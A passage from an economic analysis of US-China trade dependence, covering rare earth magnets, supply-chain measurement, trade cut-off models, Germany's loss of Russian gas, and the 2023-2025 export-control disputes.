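The effects of automation are harder to separate from those of trade. Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, found support for both as causes of the decline but thought it difficult to say how much each contributed. One reason is that the two overlap. In the 2016 study of PNTR, the exposed plants that survived came to use more machinery per worker, so trade indirectly caused some of the job losses from automation.

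Dependence is a matter of what the country can still make, and the job estimates are only a rough guide to how much capacity it lost. A factory that automates may shed half its workers and produce as much as before, while one that turns into a design office may keep its staff and produce nothing. The estimates also don't measure leverage. Furniture and textiles account for a good share of the lost jobs, but China would gain little by threatening to withhold chairs, since many countries can make them.

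### Rare earths and magnets

The American rare earth industry employed too few people to noticeably affect these totals, but in the 1980s it extended from mining to magnet making. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Mountain Pass mine in the California desert supplied most of the world's rare earths, and its owner, Molycorp, also separated the elements there. General Motors, one of two companies that independently invented neodymium magnets in the early 1980s, set up a business called Magnequench in Indiana to make them.

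Chinese producers then undercut Mountain Pass. Much of their ore came as a by-product of iron mining in Inner Mongolia, and they spent little on containing the waste. Molycorp, which had to spend more, stopped separating rare earths at Mountain Pass in 1998, after leaks from a pipeline that carried waste water into the desert. It stopped mining in 2002, when prices were low and it was having trouble getting permission to store more waste. General Motors, which was selling off parts businesses, had sold Magnequench in 1995 to a group of investors that included two Chinese companies with ties to the state. The American government reviewed the sale and allowed it. In the early 2000s the new owners closed the Indiana plant and moved its production to China.

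Each of these decisions made sense for the company involved. Molycorp had no reason to mine at a loss, and a motor maker that insisted on American magnets would have had higher costs than its competitors. Nobody was paying either company to keep capacity in reserve for the country.

Suppose twenty manufacturers buy magnets from one domestic plant, and each could save $1 million a year by buying from China. If the plant closed and China later cut off supplies, each would lose $60 million. At a 5% chance of a cut-off each year, the expected loss is $3 million a year, so all twenty would do better to pay the extra $1 million and keep the plant open. But a manufacturer that switches alone saves $1 million, and the plant will probably survive on its other nineteen customers. Every manufacturer can reason this way, so they all switch, the plant closes, and each ends up $2 million a year worse off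 on average.

The real incentive to switch was probably stronger than in this example, because a motor maker that runs out of magnets doesn't bear the cost of the stopped car plant. Buyers in the 1990s also had little reason to expect their supply to be cut off.

Closing a plant also scatters the people who know how to run it, and engineers learn rare earth separation largely by doing it. After American magnet makers left, a new US refinery would have had few customers nearby, and a new magnet maker would have had to buy its metal from China because there was no US refinery. Firms that build specialised equipment also tend to follow their customers. Pierce and Schott similarly found that plants across manufacturing were more likely to shrink or close if the industries they sold to were exposed to PNTR. Mountain Pass later reopened, but for years it sent its ore to China for refining.

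### How far China planned it

In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping said that China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" to deter foreigners from cutting off China's supplies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, quotes this in *Chained to China* (2025) as evidence of a change in policy. It argues that foreign reliance was at least a by-product of Chinese subsidies for many years and became an explicit aim only in the past five years. Lehner thinks it has been a goal for much longer.

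Xi's 2020 speech is good evidence of what he wanted then, but it came too late to explain how the reliance arose. China's share of American manufacturing imports rose from 4.5% in 1991 to 23.1% in 2011, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Xi also presented dependence on China as a defence, a year after the United States restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

Subsidies played a part, but their effect is hard to separate from that of scale. Suppose a refinery has fixed costs of $100 million a year and spends another $10 on each kilogram it produces. Its average cost is $30 a kilogram at 5 million kilograms a year and $15 at 20 million. If cheap loans help it grow from the smaller output to the larger, it will keep underselling small foreign rivals after the loans stop. A government would export cheaply whether it wanted to keep foreign rivals small, as in the model by Clayton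 and colleagues, or just wanted to keep its factories busy, so low prices don't show its motive.

For most goods, cost and scale seem enough to explain why production moved to China, with subsidies speeding up the move. The evidence that China followed a deliberate strategy is stronger for rare earths. Deng Xiaoping compared them to the Middle East's oil in 1992, and state-linked companies helped buy Magnequench three years later. Lehner cites a Wall Street Journal report that, more recently, China flooded the market when the United States tried to revive its own rare-earth industry.

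The Chinese government did not have firm control of the rare earth industry when the rest of the world came to rely on it. China had more than 100 producers, and smugglers took so much material abroad that officials could not fully control exports. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the government had reduced the number of producers to six by 2016 and closed many small refineries, partly to stop the smuggling and partly to limit pollution and control prices.

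## Measuring how much each country relies on the other

The simplest measure of how much the United States relies on China is China's share of American imports. It fell from about 21% in 2017 to 16% in 2022 and 8% in the last quarter of 2025, according to SCCEI's *China's Share of U.S. Imports Has Plunged* (2026), a brief from a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy. Infobae's *Las importaciones chinas en Estados Unidos cayeron a su nivel más bajo* (2026) puts imports from China at $539 billion in 2018, the peak year, and $308 billion in 2025.

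China's share of American goods imports has probably slipped a little further in 2026. In February the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law did not give the president power to set tariffs. Total imports then rose by more than 15%, but imports from China fell by nearly 7%, according to Equitable Growth's *The costs of the Trump administration’s tariffs diverge for countries and industries* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026) reports a goods deficit with China of $15.2 billion for July. American exports to China averaged about $9 billion a month in 2025, judging by the $200 billion deficit for that year reported in *US-China trade deficit falls to 20-year low* (2026). If exports continued at that rate, the United States imported about $24 billion of Chinese goods in July, or 7.5% of its goods imports.

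Part of the fall in China's share of US imports came from growth in total imports, rather than from replacing Chinese goods. The 40% drop in imports from China between 2017 and 2025 would by itself have cut the share from 21% to only about 13%. *How did Trump's 2025 trade war affect the decoupling* (2026), from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, attributes much of the shift towards Taiwan and Mexico to equipment for AI data centres. The data-centre boom has continued, and goods imports reached a record $365 billion in October 2026, according to *US goods trade deficit deteriorates further as AI helps to lift imports* (2026).

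The two governments also disagree about how much they trade. According to Gazeta.ru's *Трамп сообщил, что доля Китая в импорте США достигла минимума* (2026), Chinese customs officials recorded $420 billion of exports to the United States in 2025, 36% more than the Americans counted as imports. High tariffs give importers a reason to understate the value of goods, and the two countries may treat small parcels and goods shipped through other ports differently. American data may therefore exaggerate the fall.

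### Chinese parts in other countries' goods

Customs officials credit the whole price of a product to the country where it took its final form, even if most of the parts came from elsewhere. Economists correct for this with input-output tables. Suppose an American maker of washing machines spends $10 of every $100 on Chinese motors and $20 on Mexican control units. If Chinese parts make up 30% of the value of a control unit, the company relies on China for $10 + 0.3 × $20 = $16, but only $10 of that appears in trade with China. The calculation then continues back through every earlier stage. If A is the table of inputs needed per dollar of output, the total requirement is

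I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

where I stands for the finished product, A for its direct inputs, A² for the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

In *Hidden Exposure*, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) used such tables to show that the United States relies on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, much more than ordinary trade data suggest. They still considered this reliance modest for the economy as a whole.

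*Measuring FDI and Trade-related Interdependence Across Countries* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also separates foreign-owned companies from domestic ones. A foreign carmaker's American plant may get its parts through its parent company's network, but ordinary tables group it with American firms. Separating the two tripled the estimate of supply-chain activity in a companion paper, *Accounting for Global Supply Chains* (2025). The totals therefore cover more than reliance on imports, and a foreign government would find it harder to shut a factory in Ohio than to stop a shipment.

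*U.S.-China Economic Interdependence Has Shifted, Not Disappeared*, a summary from SCCEI, reports estimates that under 10% of American production depended on global supply chains in 2020, compared with a quarter to a third of American consumption. The share is higher for consumption partly because consumption includes imported finished goods, such as phones, that American factories don't use. Another reason is that the United States mostly produces services, which need few foreign inputs.

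China accounted for about 15% of the value in the part of American consumption that depended on foreign trade, up from under 5% in 2000. Its share of that part was nearly 44% in electronics and 56% in textiles. More than 80% of textile consumption depended on foreign trade, so Chinese value still made up roughly 45% of all textile consumption.

A shortage of finished goods usually gives a supplier less leverage than a shortage of parts, since people can keep wearing last year's coat. Essential parts, such as the magnets in a car, are hard to identify from input-output tables because the tables combine thousands of products into a few dozen industries and measure everything by value.

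### Rerouting through Mexico and Vietnam

Suppose an American shop replaces a $100 Chinese television with a $100 Vietnamese one. The Chinese television contained $75 of Chinese work and parts, and the Vietnamese one contains $60. Recorded imports from China fall by $100, but reliance on Chinese production falls by only $15.

China's direct share of American imports fell by 5 percentage points between 2017 and 2022, but its share of the value contained in those imports hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 15.3%. These figures come from Alfaro and Chor's *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade*, as summarised by SCCEI. Vietnam and Mexico had each gained just over 2 percentage points of American imports by 2024, and both buy many of their components from China. Wang and colleagues found that the Chinese inputs reaching American producers through other countries grew from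 under $5 billion in 2000 to over $30 billion in 2020. Mexico accounted for about a quarter of the China-linked inputs in American production.

The new suppliers do more than relabel Chinese goods. The Centre for Economic Policy Research estimated that simple rerouting doesn't explain most of the growth in Vietnamese and Mexican exports to the United States, according to CursDeGuvernare's *America se rupe de China*. A Vietnamese factory that assembles Chinese parts does real work, and its owners can look for parts elsewhere. The value figures also stop in 2022, and China's direct share has halved since then. Alfaro and Chor found that in 2021 to 2024 the shift had spread to goods whose suppliers are hard to change, so reliance may have fallen a good deal more by now. Richard Baldwin, however, told Brookings that disengaging from China would be much slower than many people think, and perhaps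 impossible, because China makes so many intermediate goods.

Reliance through a third country probably also gives China less leverage than direct reliance of the same size. To cut off the American buyer of a Vietnamese television, China would have to stop selling parts to the Vietnamese factory or persuade its owners not to sell to Americans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission expects companies to resist when they have to choose between Chinese and American rules.

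### Tests for single products

China's share of American imports fell in clothing, footwear and toys but rose in several categories that contain rare earths, base metals and drug ingredients. Analysts have to examine products one at a time to find this kind of dependence.

They often begin with the Herfindahl index, the modern version of Hirschman's measure of concentration, applied here to the suppliers of one product. With shares in percentages, the index runs up to 10,000. Take two imported products, one with suppliers at 90% and 10% and the other with suppliers at 40%, 30% and 30%:

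90² + 10² = 8,200

40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400

The product with two suppliers looks far riskier, but the index can understate or overstate the risk. If the other product's three suppliers all buy an essential ingredient from the same Chinese plant, a shutdown there would stop all three. A product with an index of 8,200 may be safe if its main supplier is only the cheapest of many.

China's share of world supply helps separate these cases. Suppose the United States uses 5% of the world's output of a product and gets 90% of that from China, so it would need to replace 4.5% of world output after a cut-off. Producers elsewhere could fill the gap by expanding about 6% if China makes 20% of the world's supply, but they would have to expand by 45% if China makes 90%. American buyers could also outbid those producers' other customers, who would then buy from China instead, but that works only if China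 keeps supplying everyone else.

The US Commerce Department used import data to screen the whole economy and found that 71 industries get at least 70% of their imports from China and Russia. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't show how much each industry produces domestically, and the trade categories are too broad to identify particular components. Import data also can't show whether a substitute would work. An engineer or a doctor has to judge that.

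### Drug ingredients and circuit boards

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission combines these tests in a list of six conditions. It considers the United States most vulnerable when:

1. Americans rely heavily on Chinese content at some stage of production or use.
2. The product has no easy substitute.
3. Other suppliers don't exist, or China can pressure them not to sell.
4. An important supply chain can't work without the product.
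5. Other producers would need a long time to expand.
6. The product is hard to stockpile.

The United States relies on China more for the active ingredients in generic drugs, the chemicals that treat the illness, than for the finished medicines. Only 3% of American generic drugs taken by mouth come from China, compared with 60% from India, but Indian companies buy many of their active ingredients from China. The Commission estimated that India imports 35% of the active ingredients it needs and that 70% of those imports are Chinese, so Chinese ingredients make up 0.35 × 0.70 = 24.5% of India's supply. India provides 47.2% of the active ingredients in American generics, which gives an indirect reliance on China of 11.6%. Another 13% comes from China directly, for a total of 24.6%.

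That estimate assumes that Chinese ingredients are spread evenly across Indian drugs. It also relies on companies' filings with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which show who could make an ingredient but not how much they sell. Estimates for the chemicals used to make active ingredients are even rougher, with anywhere from a quarter to half of American generics depending on China for them. The Indian government says only that "most" of these chemicals come from China, which the Commission took to mean between 51% and 99%.

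Some drugs depend on China far more than the average of about 25%, which would be manageable if it applied to every drug. Researchers at the Brookings Institution identified 36 drugs whose ingredient makers in current use were all in China, including seven on the FDA's list of essential medicines. Antibiotics that appear to depend entirely on China include lincomycin, which doctors give to patients with serious infections who are allergic to penicillin. Finding a new source can take a long time because the FDA has to approve it. Medicines also expire, and a federal reserve meant to hold two years' supply of active ingredients held 1% of that amount in March 2024. These drugs meet nearly all of the conditions, though China would damage its reputation by withholding medicine, and would need India's cooperation to stop the indirect supply.

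Printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the components in almost every electronic device, are a less clear case. China makes more than half of the world's supply, and 67% of the dense, many-layered boards used in advanced electronics. The United States makes 4%, down from 30% twenty-five years ago. But American factories imported only $786 million of bare boards from China in 2024, or 30% of imported boards, and Taiwan supplied almost as many. Most of the Chinese boards that reach Americans are inside finished electronics, and China could stop those only by giving up a large export business or checking where a huge number of devices were going.

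The Commission contradicts itself about the likely damage. It warns in its key findings that losing Chinese boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, but predicts in its case study that a ban on direct sales would cause only a local and short-lived disruption. The case study has better evidence because it identifies other suppliers. However, it also relies on the boards used by American producers being worth only 0.1% of GDP, and the magnets showed that a low value does not protect against disruption. Manufacturers design each board for a particular device, so changing suppliers takes time. A short disruption is plausible for simple boards but less so for dense ones.

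### What China needs from the United States

China relies on the United States more as a customer than as a supplier. In 2025 it imported $140 billion of American goods, according to Chinese data, a third of what it exported to the United States. About 15% of Chinese production depended on global supply chains for inputs in 2020, down from a peak of about 21% in the mid-2000s. Foreign buyers purchased 16% to 20% of what China produced, and the United States accounted for 16% to 17% of that demand, according to SCCEI. Multiplying these shares suggests that American buyers purchased about 3% of Chinese production.

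That is close to an older estimate in The Conference Board's *US-China trade relations* that American consumption supported 3.1% of China's economy in 2014, while Chinese consumption supported 0.7% of the American economy. On this measure China had more to lose. But a factory that loses a customer can cut its prices or look for another buyer, while one that loses an essential part has to stop production.

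China's most serious needs are also for particular products, such as jet engines and advanced chips. These meet most of the six conditions with the countries reversed, because they are essential, take many years to develop, and have few other suppliers, mostly in countries allied with the United States. Comparable figures for individual products are harder to find for China's reliance than for America's. Chinese customers provided 19% of the revenue of the American chipmaker Texas Instruments in 2024 and 25% of that of another, onsemi, but these companies mostly sell older kinds of chips. Under announced plans, China's share of world capacity for those chips will rise from 34% in 2024 to 47% by 2027, so it will need the American ones less. The revenue figures also measure what the American companies would lose if those sales stopped.

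Either country can rely little on the other on average and still rely heavily on it for a few products. Suppose a country spends the same amount on each of 1,000 products, and a rival supplies 90% of each of ten products and 4% of each of the other 990. The country's average reliance on the rival is 4.9%. If the country replaced the rival with new suppliers for all ten, the average would fall only to 4.0%.

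## Models of a sudden break in trade

Trade figures cover purchases made while trade continues. To estimate what a cut-off would cost, economists have to model how buyers and sellers would respond, and their estimates depend heavily on how quickly they assume buyers can find substitutes.

The resulting estimates can be hard to reconcile. Bhattathiripad and Veetil calculate that ending all trade with China would cost the United States 0.56% of its gross output, while Bogmans and colleagues put the cost of losing 80% of rare earth inputs alone at 1.5% of GDP. Rare earths are part of what China sells, so losing them can't do more damage than losing all trade with China. The difference between gross output and GDP probably explains little of the gap.

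### Cutting every link between two countries

Bhattathiripad and Veetil use the OECD's 2022 input-output table, which covers 50 industries in each of 80 economies. For each of the 3,160 possible pairs of economies, they cut all trade in both directions and calculate where production settles.

In one model of a sudden break, 10% of the barred trade still gets through. Prices stay fixed, so buyers can't outbid each other. When a supplier is cut off, the buyer orders more of the same input from its other suppliers, with most of the extra orders going to those it already used most. Sellers that lose customers divide their unsold goods among their remaining customers in the same way. But 30% of the displaced trade is lost. If American factories bought $100 million of Chinese machine parts before the break, $10 million would still arrive from China, $63 million would come from other suppliers,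 and $27 million would be lost.

Missing inputs then hold back production. The efficiency of a factory's bundle of inputs is

e = (a₁θ₁^ρ + a₂θ₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

where each a is one industry's share of the factory's purchases and each θ is the fraction of the usual supply from that industry that still arrives. Bhattathiripad and Veetil set ρ at −1, which means an elasticity of substitution between different inputs of 0.5. The factory can make up for a missing input with others, but not easily.

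Suppose electronics are 20% of a factory's purchases and 30% of those electronics came from China. Losing 27% of the Chinese part leaves the factory with 91.9% of its usual electronics, so

e = 1 / (0.2/0.919 + 0.8) = 0.983

If purchased inputs make up half of the factory's costs, and labour and capital the other half, applying the formula again gives 0.991, so the factory can fill 99.1% of its orders. Its customers then run slightly short of supplies, and so do their customers. Meanwhile, exporters that have lost foreign buyers order less from their own suppliers. The calculation is repeated until production stops falling.

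A full break costs China 1.37% of its economic activity and the United States 0.56%. Three fifths of China's loss comes from lost customers, above all American households, while most of the American loss comes from missing inputs. Bhattathiripad and Veetil measure the asymmetry as the difference between the two losses divided by their sum:

(1.37 − 0.56) / (1.37 + 0.56) = 0.42

A score of 0 would mean equal losses, and 1 would mean that one side bore the entire loss. The United States and China score 0.42, which means that China bears 71% of their combined percentage loss. Their relationship is fairly balanced by comparison with others, since the weaker side bears 81% in the median pair of countries and Canada bears 90% in a break with the United States.

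The American trade deficit with China has almost no effect on this result. Evening out the trade would change the asymmetry by less than 0.01. The United States buys many finished goods from China, and losing them would not idle American factories. This offsets the advantage that China's surplus might otherwise give it, since a lost dollar of imported inputs typically costs a country $2.70 of activity, compared with $1.60 for a lost dollar of exports.

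The size of the losses depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of displaced trade is lost. Losses rise almost in proportion to that share, so at 60% both countries would lose roughly twice as much, and the asymmetry between them would hardly change. Bhattathiripad and Veetil tried thirteen combinations of assumptions, and the same side stayed stronger in at least 99% of pairs. But they used one share for every product, so their tests don't cover the case where one country's imports are much harder to replace than the other's.

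### Whether the stronger side starts the dispute

Bhattathiripad and Veetil also compared their measure with 45 decisions to restrict goods trade between 1998 and 2022, running the model on the trade table for the year of each decision. The country or group that started the dispute was the stronger side in 32 of 36 cases. If the stronger and weaker sides had been equally likely to start each dispute, the chance of 32 or more such cases would be about one in a million. In a larger database of sanctions, the stronger side imposed them in 170 of 185 episodes.

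This is weaker support than it looks. The larger economy is the stronger side in 94% of all pairs, so ranking countries by size alone would probably have done almost as well. The United States and China, which are stronger than nearly every other country, started 17 of the 36 disputes. The test also concerns who starts a dispute, not who gives way. Six of the nine retaliations in the collection came from the weaker side, including China's against the United States in 2018.

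One of the four exceptions is China's action against Japan in 2010, in which China is very slightly the weaker side according to the model. During that dispute, Japanese buyers reported that shipments of Chinese rare earths had stopped. A model with 50 industries is too coarse to measure how much that mattered.

### Why a missing metal does not show up

Bhattathiripad and Veetil treat deliveries from different sellers in the same industry as interchangeable. Suppose a car plant makes 10% of its purchases from the industry that includes magnets, and magnets are 1% of those purchases. If every magnet disappears, the plant still has 99% of its usual supplies from that industry, and the formula gives

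e = 1 / (0.1/0.99 + 0.9) = 0.999

In the model, when the plant loses its supply of magnets, its inputs become 0.1% less efficient, as if it could fit extra brackets instead. A real plant would stop production. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (Veetil, 2026) uses an earlier model that can cut off a single foreign industry, but an industry is still far too broad a category to isolate the supply of magnets.

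A model that gave magnets their own industry would still understate the loss from a shortage. Magnets would be 0.1% of the plant's purchases, and if 60% of them failed to arrive, the formula would give a loss of only 0.15%. This is because an elasticity of 0.5 lets other inputs make up for most of the shortage. Over a few weeks, the plant would actually build 60% fewer cars. A model of a bottleneck therefore has to separate out the scarce item and allow very little substitution for it.

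### Models of a single material

The US Geological Survey has built models that follow one mineral at a time. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, considered two metals used in chips, fibre-optic cables and infrared lenses. They first estimated how a year without Chinese exports would change the price and quantity available elsewhere. For gallium, they found that a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity that buyers want by about 0.53%. The price rises to about 2.58 times its old level, and the quantity falls to

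2.58^(−0.53) = 0.605

or 39.5% less than before. The second stage divides the remaining gallium among some 400 American industries, keeping production as close as possible to its old pattern. Only the part of each industry's output that uses gallium needs it, so a shortage doesn't directly stop chip production that uses none.

Nassar and colleagues estimated that a halt in China's gallium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.1 billion, or 0.013%, with a range from $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Only 6.1% of the loss comes from higher prices. Nearly all of it comes from goods that manufacturers couldn't make without gallium, which is expected because the metal is worth much less than the devices that contain it. The estimated loss for germanium is only $0.4 billion, because stocks elsewhere could replace up to 58% of China's exports.

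The later *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) covers 84 minerals and more than 1,200 scenarios. In each scenario, the United States loses its imports of one mineral from one country for a year. Losing Chinese gallium costs $1.4 billion in this study, and losing Chinese germanium costs $0.8 billion. These figures are not corrections of the earlier ones, because in the 2025 study China cuts off only the United States, and other countries can send it some of their own production.

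The largest loss in any Chinese scenario is $4.5 billion, for samarium, a rare earth used in magnets that withstand high temperatures. Almost half of that loss falls on makers of guided missiles and space vehicles, and another third on makers of navigation and detection instruments. Buyers need samarium so badly that the researchers had to cap its price at the point where it would consume a buyer's entire contribution to GDP. A $4.5 billion loss is trivial for the American economy, but GDP is a poor guide to how much a government would concede to keep making missiles. Losing Chinese neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, would cost only $383 million, because other countries have begun to produce more of it. Losing South African rhodium, which carmakers use in catalytic converters, would cost $64 billion, the most of any scenario, but the study estimates only a 4% chance of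 this happening.

At the other extreme, the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that full Chinese controls on rare earths would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States. The IEA puts the equivalent worldwide figure for battery-grade graphite at over $300 billion. These estimates add up the value of the production that depends on the material, so a $40,000 car containing $20 of rare earths would count for much closer to $40,000 than to $20.

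| Estimate for the United States | What it loses | Cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nassar and colleagues, 2024 | Chinese gallium exports to all countries | $3.1 billion | 0.013% |
| Nassar and colleagues, 2025 | Its own imports of Chinese samarium | $4.5 billion | about 0.02% |
| Bogmans and colleagues | 80% of all rare earth inputs | about $450 billion | 1.5% |
| IEA | Rare earths under full Chinese controls | over $1.5 trillion at risk | about 5% |

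The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Geological Survey models the loss of one mineral at a time, and its researchers warn against adding up the results, since several shortages can hit the same factory. They also trace minerals only as far as materials such as magnets, so their figures leave out the losses of an American car plant that can no longer import finished motors. Their estimates are therefore probably too low for minerals that mostly enter the country inside components. The IEA's figure is best read as an upper limit, because factories would have some stocks and other suppliers, and would save scarce magnets for their most valuable products. None of these estimates covers what China would lose without American chips or jet engines, so they can't provide a better figure for the asymmetry than 0.42.

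### What happened when Germany lost Russian gas

Few of these forecasts have been tested by a real cut-off on the scale they describe, though forecasts for Germany came close. Germany got about 55% of its gas imports from Russia in 2021, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, German economists argued publicly about what losing that gas would cost. *What If?*, by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, predicted a loss of between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Germany's central bank put the loss at about 5% in a severe scenario, and the economist Tom Krebs estimated that the gas shortage could reduce production by 3% to 8%. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a sudden stop could destroy the whole economy.

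The disagreement was largely about one number. Suppose gas is 1% of a country's spending and the supply falls by 30%. The formula for a factory's inputs, applied to the whole economy, gives these losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0 | 30% |

Bachmann and colleagues used elasticities of around 0.1 for gas. An elasticity of 0.05 gives a loss nearly five times as large, and nobody could reliably tell which value was right, because Germany had never had a shortage like this.

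Russia cut the flow through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it around the end of August. The German government never had to ration gas. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann found in *The Power of Substitution* (2023) that gas use fell by about 20%, including 26% in industry and 17% in households. Germany also got more gas from Norway and more liquefied gas by ship. Production fell steeply in industries that use a lot of energy but only slightly in industry as a whole, partly because companies could import the products that take the most gas to make, such as ammonia for fertiliser, and carry on with the later stages. The economy shrank by less than 1% in 2023.

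Moll and Schularick had helped write the 2022 forecast, so they were judging their own work. Critics say Germany was lucky, since the winter was mild and China bought less liquefied gas than usual during its pandemic lockdowns. The government also spent heavily to buy gas and protect customers from high prices. Krebs and the economist Isabella Weber argue that Germany's output fell much further below its prewar trend than the mild recession suggests.

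Luck probably made the adjustment cheaper, but substitution better explains why there was no collapse. Gas stores were still about two-thirds full when the winter ended, so Germany could probably have got through a colder one. Mild weather also explains little of the saving in industry, which uses most of its gas for production, not heating. The outcome doesn't show how much an immediate stop in March 2022 would have cost, since Germany had almost six months to fill its stores and find other suppliers.

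### When each kind of model is right

In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model, a complete break with Russia costs Germany 0.57%, near the bottom of the range that Bachmann and colleagues predicted. The model does reasonably well here even though it does not treat gas specially. Its assumption that suppliers are interchangeable is realistic for gas, since Norwegian gas can replace Russian gas, and Russian supplies stopped slowly enough for buyers to switch.

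An average model is a sensible choice when two countries break off most of their trade, or when the lost product is standard and many other suppliers sell it. It also includes losses that a study of one metal leaves out, such as the customers that Chinese clothing factories would lose. A bottleneck model is better when the product is specialised, one country makes nearly all of it, and the shortage arrives before anyone can adapt.

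How long stocks last and how long it takes to find another supplier matter as much as which product is cut off. A car plant that has two weeks' stock of magnets and needs ten weeks to find another supplier will lose eight weeks of production, about 15% of its annual output, less whatever it makes up later with overtime. With ten weeks' stock it loses nothing, even if China makes 94% of the world's magnets.

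A government that wants leverage can choose which products to withhold, and it will look for ones that buyers have little of in stock and can't quickly replace. China would probably lose more than the United States in a total break in trade between them, as the asymmetry of 0.42 suggests. But if China withholds only magnets, it keeps most of its American customers and avoids the largest part of its loss in the model.

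## The export restrictions of 2023 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. It wanted to slow China's military use of advanced computing and did not offer to lift the controls in return for anything, so they were meant to deny China the technology rather than to gain leverage. China responded with export controls on minerals. These had little effect on US policy until 2025, when a shortage of magnets stopped production at car plants and the United States began to bargain over its own export controls.

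### Gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept selling to China at first by making slower chips that stayed under the American limits. The United States restricted those too in October 2023 and added more controls in December 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission matches most of China's measures to an American one:

| China's measure | American action it followed |
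|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Chip controls of October 2022 |
| October 2023: licences for graphite | Chip controls of October 2023 |
| August 2024: licences for antimony | Probably talks with allies about controls on chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024: ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Chip controls of December 2024 |
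| February 2025: licences for some tungsten, indium and other metal products | Tariffs of February 2025 |
| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Tariffs of April 2025 |
| October 2025: licences for five more rare earths, and rules for foreign goods | Controls on companies half owned by blacklisted firms |

Some of these restrictions are more clearly responses to American actions than others. China announced the December 2024 ban one day after the American controls, but it announced the gallium licences nine months after the controls that supposedly prompted them. In July 2025, it restricted exports of battery technology with no obvious American trigger.

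The early measures mostly delayed supplies. Gallium and germanium exports halted in August 2023 while exporters applied for licences, and later resumed. The 2024 ban was stricter. For the first time, China used a legal power to stop companies in other countries from passing its minerals on, and it warned South Korean makers of transformers and batteries that they could be punished for selling products containing them to the United States. American buyers still got antimony, much of it apparently Chinese metal sent through Thailand and Mexico.

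The United States kept tightening its chip controls throughout this period, which is consistent with the very small loss that Nassar and colleagues estimated for a halt in Chinese gallium exports.

### Why magnet exports collapsed

President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world on April 2, 2025. Two days later China began requiring licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and magnets containing them. The two countries continued to retaliate, and soon American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125%.

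China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare earth magnets in May 2025, 74% less than a year earlier and the lowest monthly total since February 2020, according to GDN Online. Only magnets with the controlled elements needed a licence, but SMM (2025), a metals information service, explained that all rare earth magnets share one customs code. Customs officers held shipments while they checked what was in them, so the rule also delayed magnets that did not need a licence.

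The Standard's *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs* (2025) reported that China's total rare earth exports rose 23% from April to May. The total did not reflect the shortage because the controls left out most of what China sells by weight. By then, several European car-parts plants had stopped production, and European chip companies were warning that they had only weeks of supplies left. The shortage also affected Ford's Chicago plant.

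The controls applied to every country, but they hit the United States hardest. It received 46 tonnes of magnets in May, down 93% from a monthly average of 621 tonnes in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Chinese exports of rare earth magnets rebound in July* (2025). High tariffs may also have reduced American orders, though carmakers that were close to shutting down had a strong reason to pay them.

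### Geneva and London

Negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025 and cut both countries' tariffs by 115 percentage points, leaving 30% on Chinese goods and 10% on American ones. China also agreed to suspend the countermeasures it had taken since April 2. The United States understood this to include the licences China required for magnet exports, and accused China of breaking the agreement when magnets still did not arrive. China objected to an American warning that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could violate export controls.

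In late May the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software, engine parts for the C919 passenger jet, and ethane, a gas that Chinese plants turn into plastics. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of the world's advanced chip-design software, so the United States could use this chokepoint to counter China's. Chinese chip designers lost access to updates and support for about five weeks, which was too short to show how long they could have managed without them.

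The two sides met again in London in June. China then said it had approved a "certain number" of rare earth licences, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets plummet in May* (2025). In early July, the United States lifted the limits on software and engine parts. Magnet shipments to the United States recovered to about 353 tonnes in June and 619 tonnes in July, almost exactly the 2024 average.

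In July the United States also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after restricting them in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Reuters that the chips were part of the deal on magnets. That is the most direct official statement that the United States made a concession in exchange for minerals. But Lutnick had a motive for making it, because members of Congress were attacking the sales and he could defend them as necessary to keep car plants open.

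China gained little from these exchanges that it did not already have in March. Before the dispute, it could already buy the software, the engine parts and the H20, and American tariffs were still higher than when the dispute began. China had used its leverage to reverse new American measures, and the United States had used its own to end the magnet shortage.

### The 0.1% rule and the Busan truce

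On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export controls to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, the Entity List. This "50 percent rule" immediately brought in thousands of subsidiaries. China responded on October 9 with its widest controls yet. The new rules added five rare earths, battery materials, and rare earth processing technology, and banned sales for military use.

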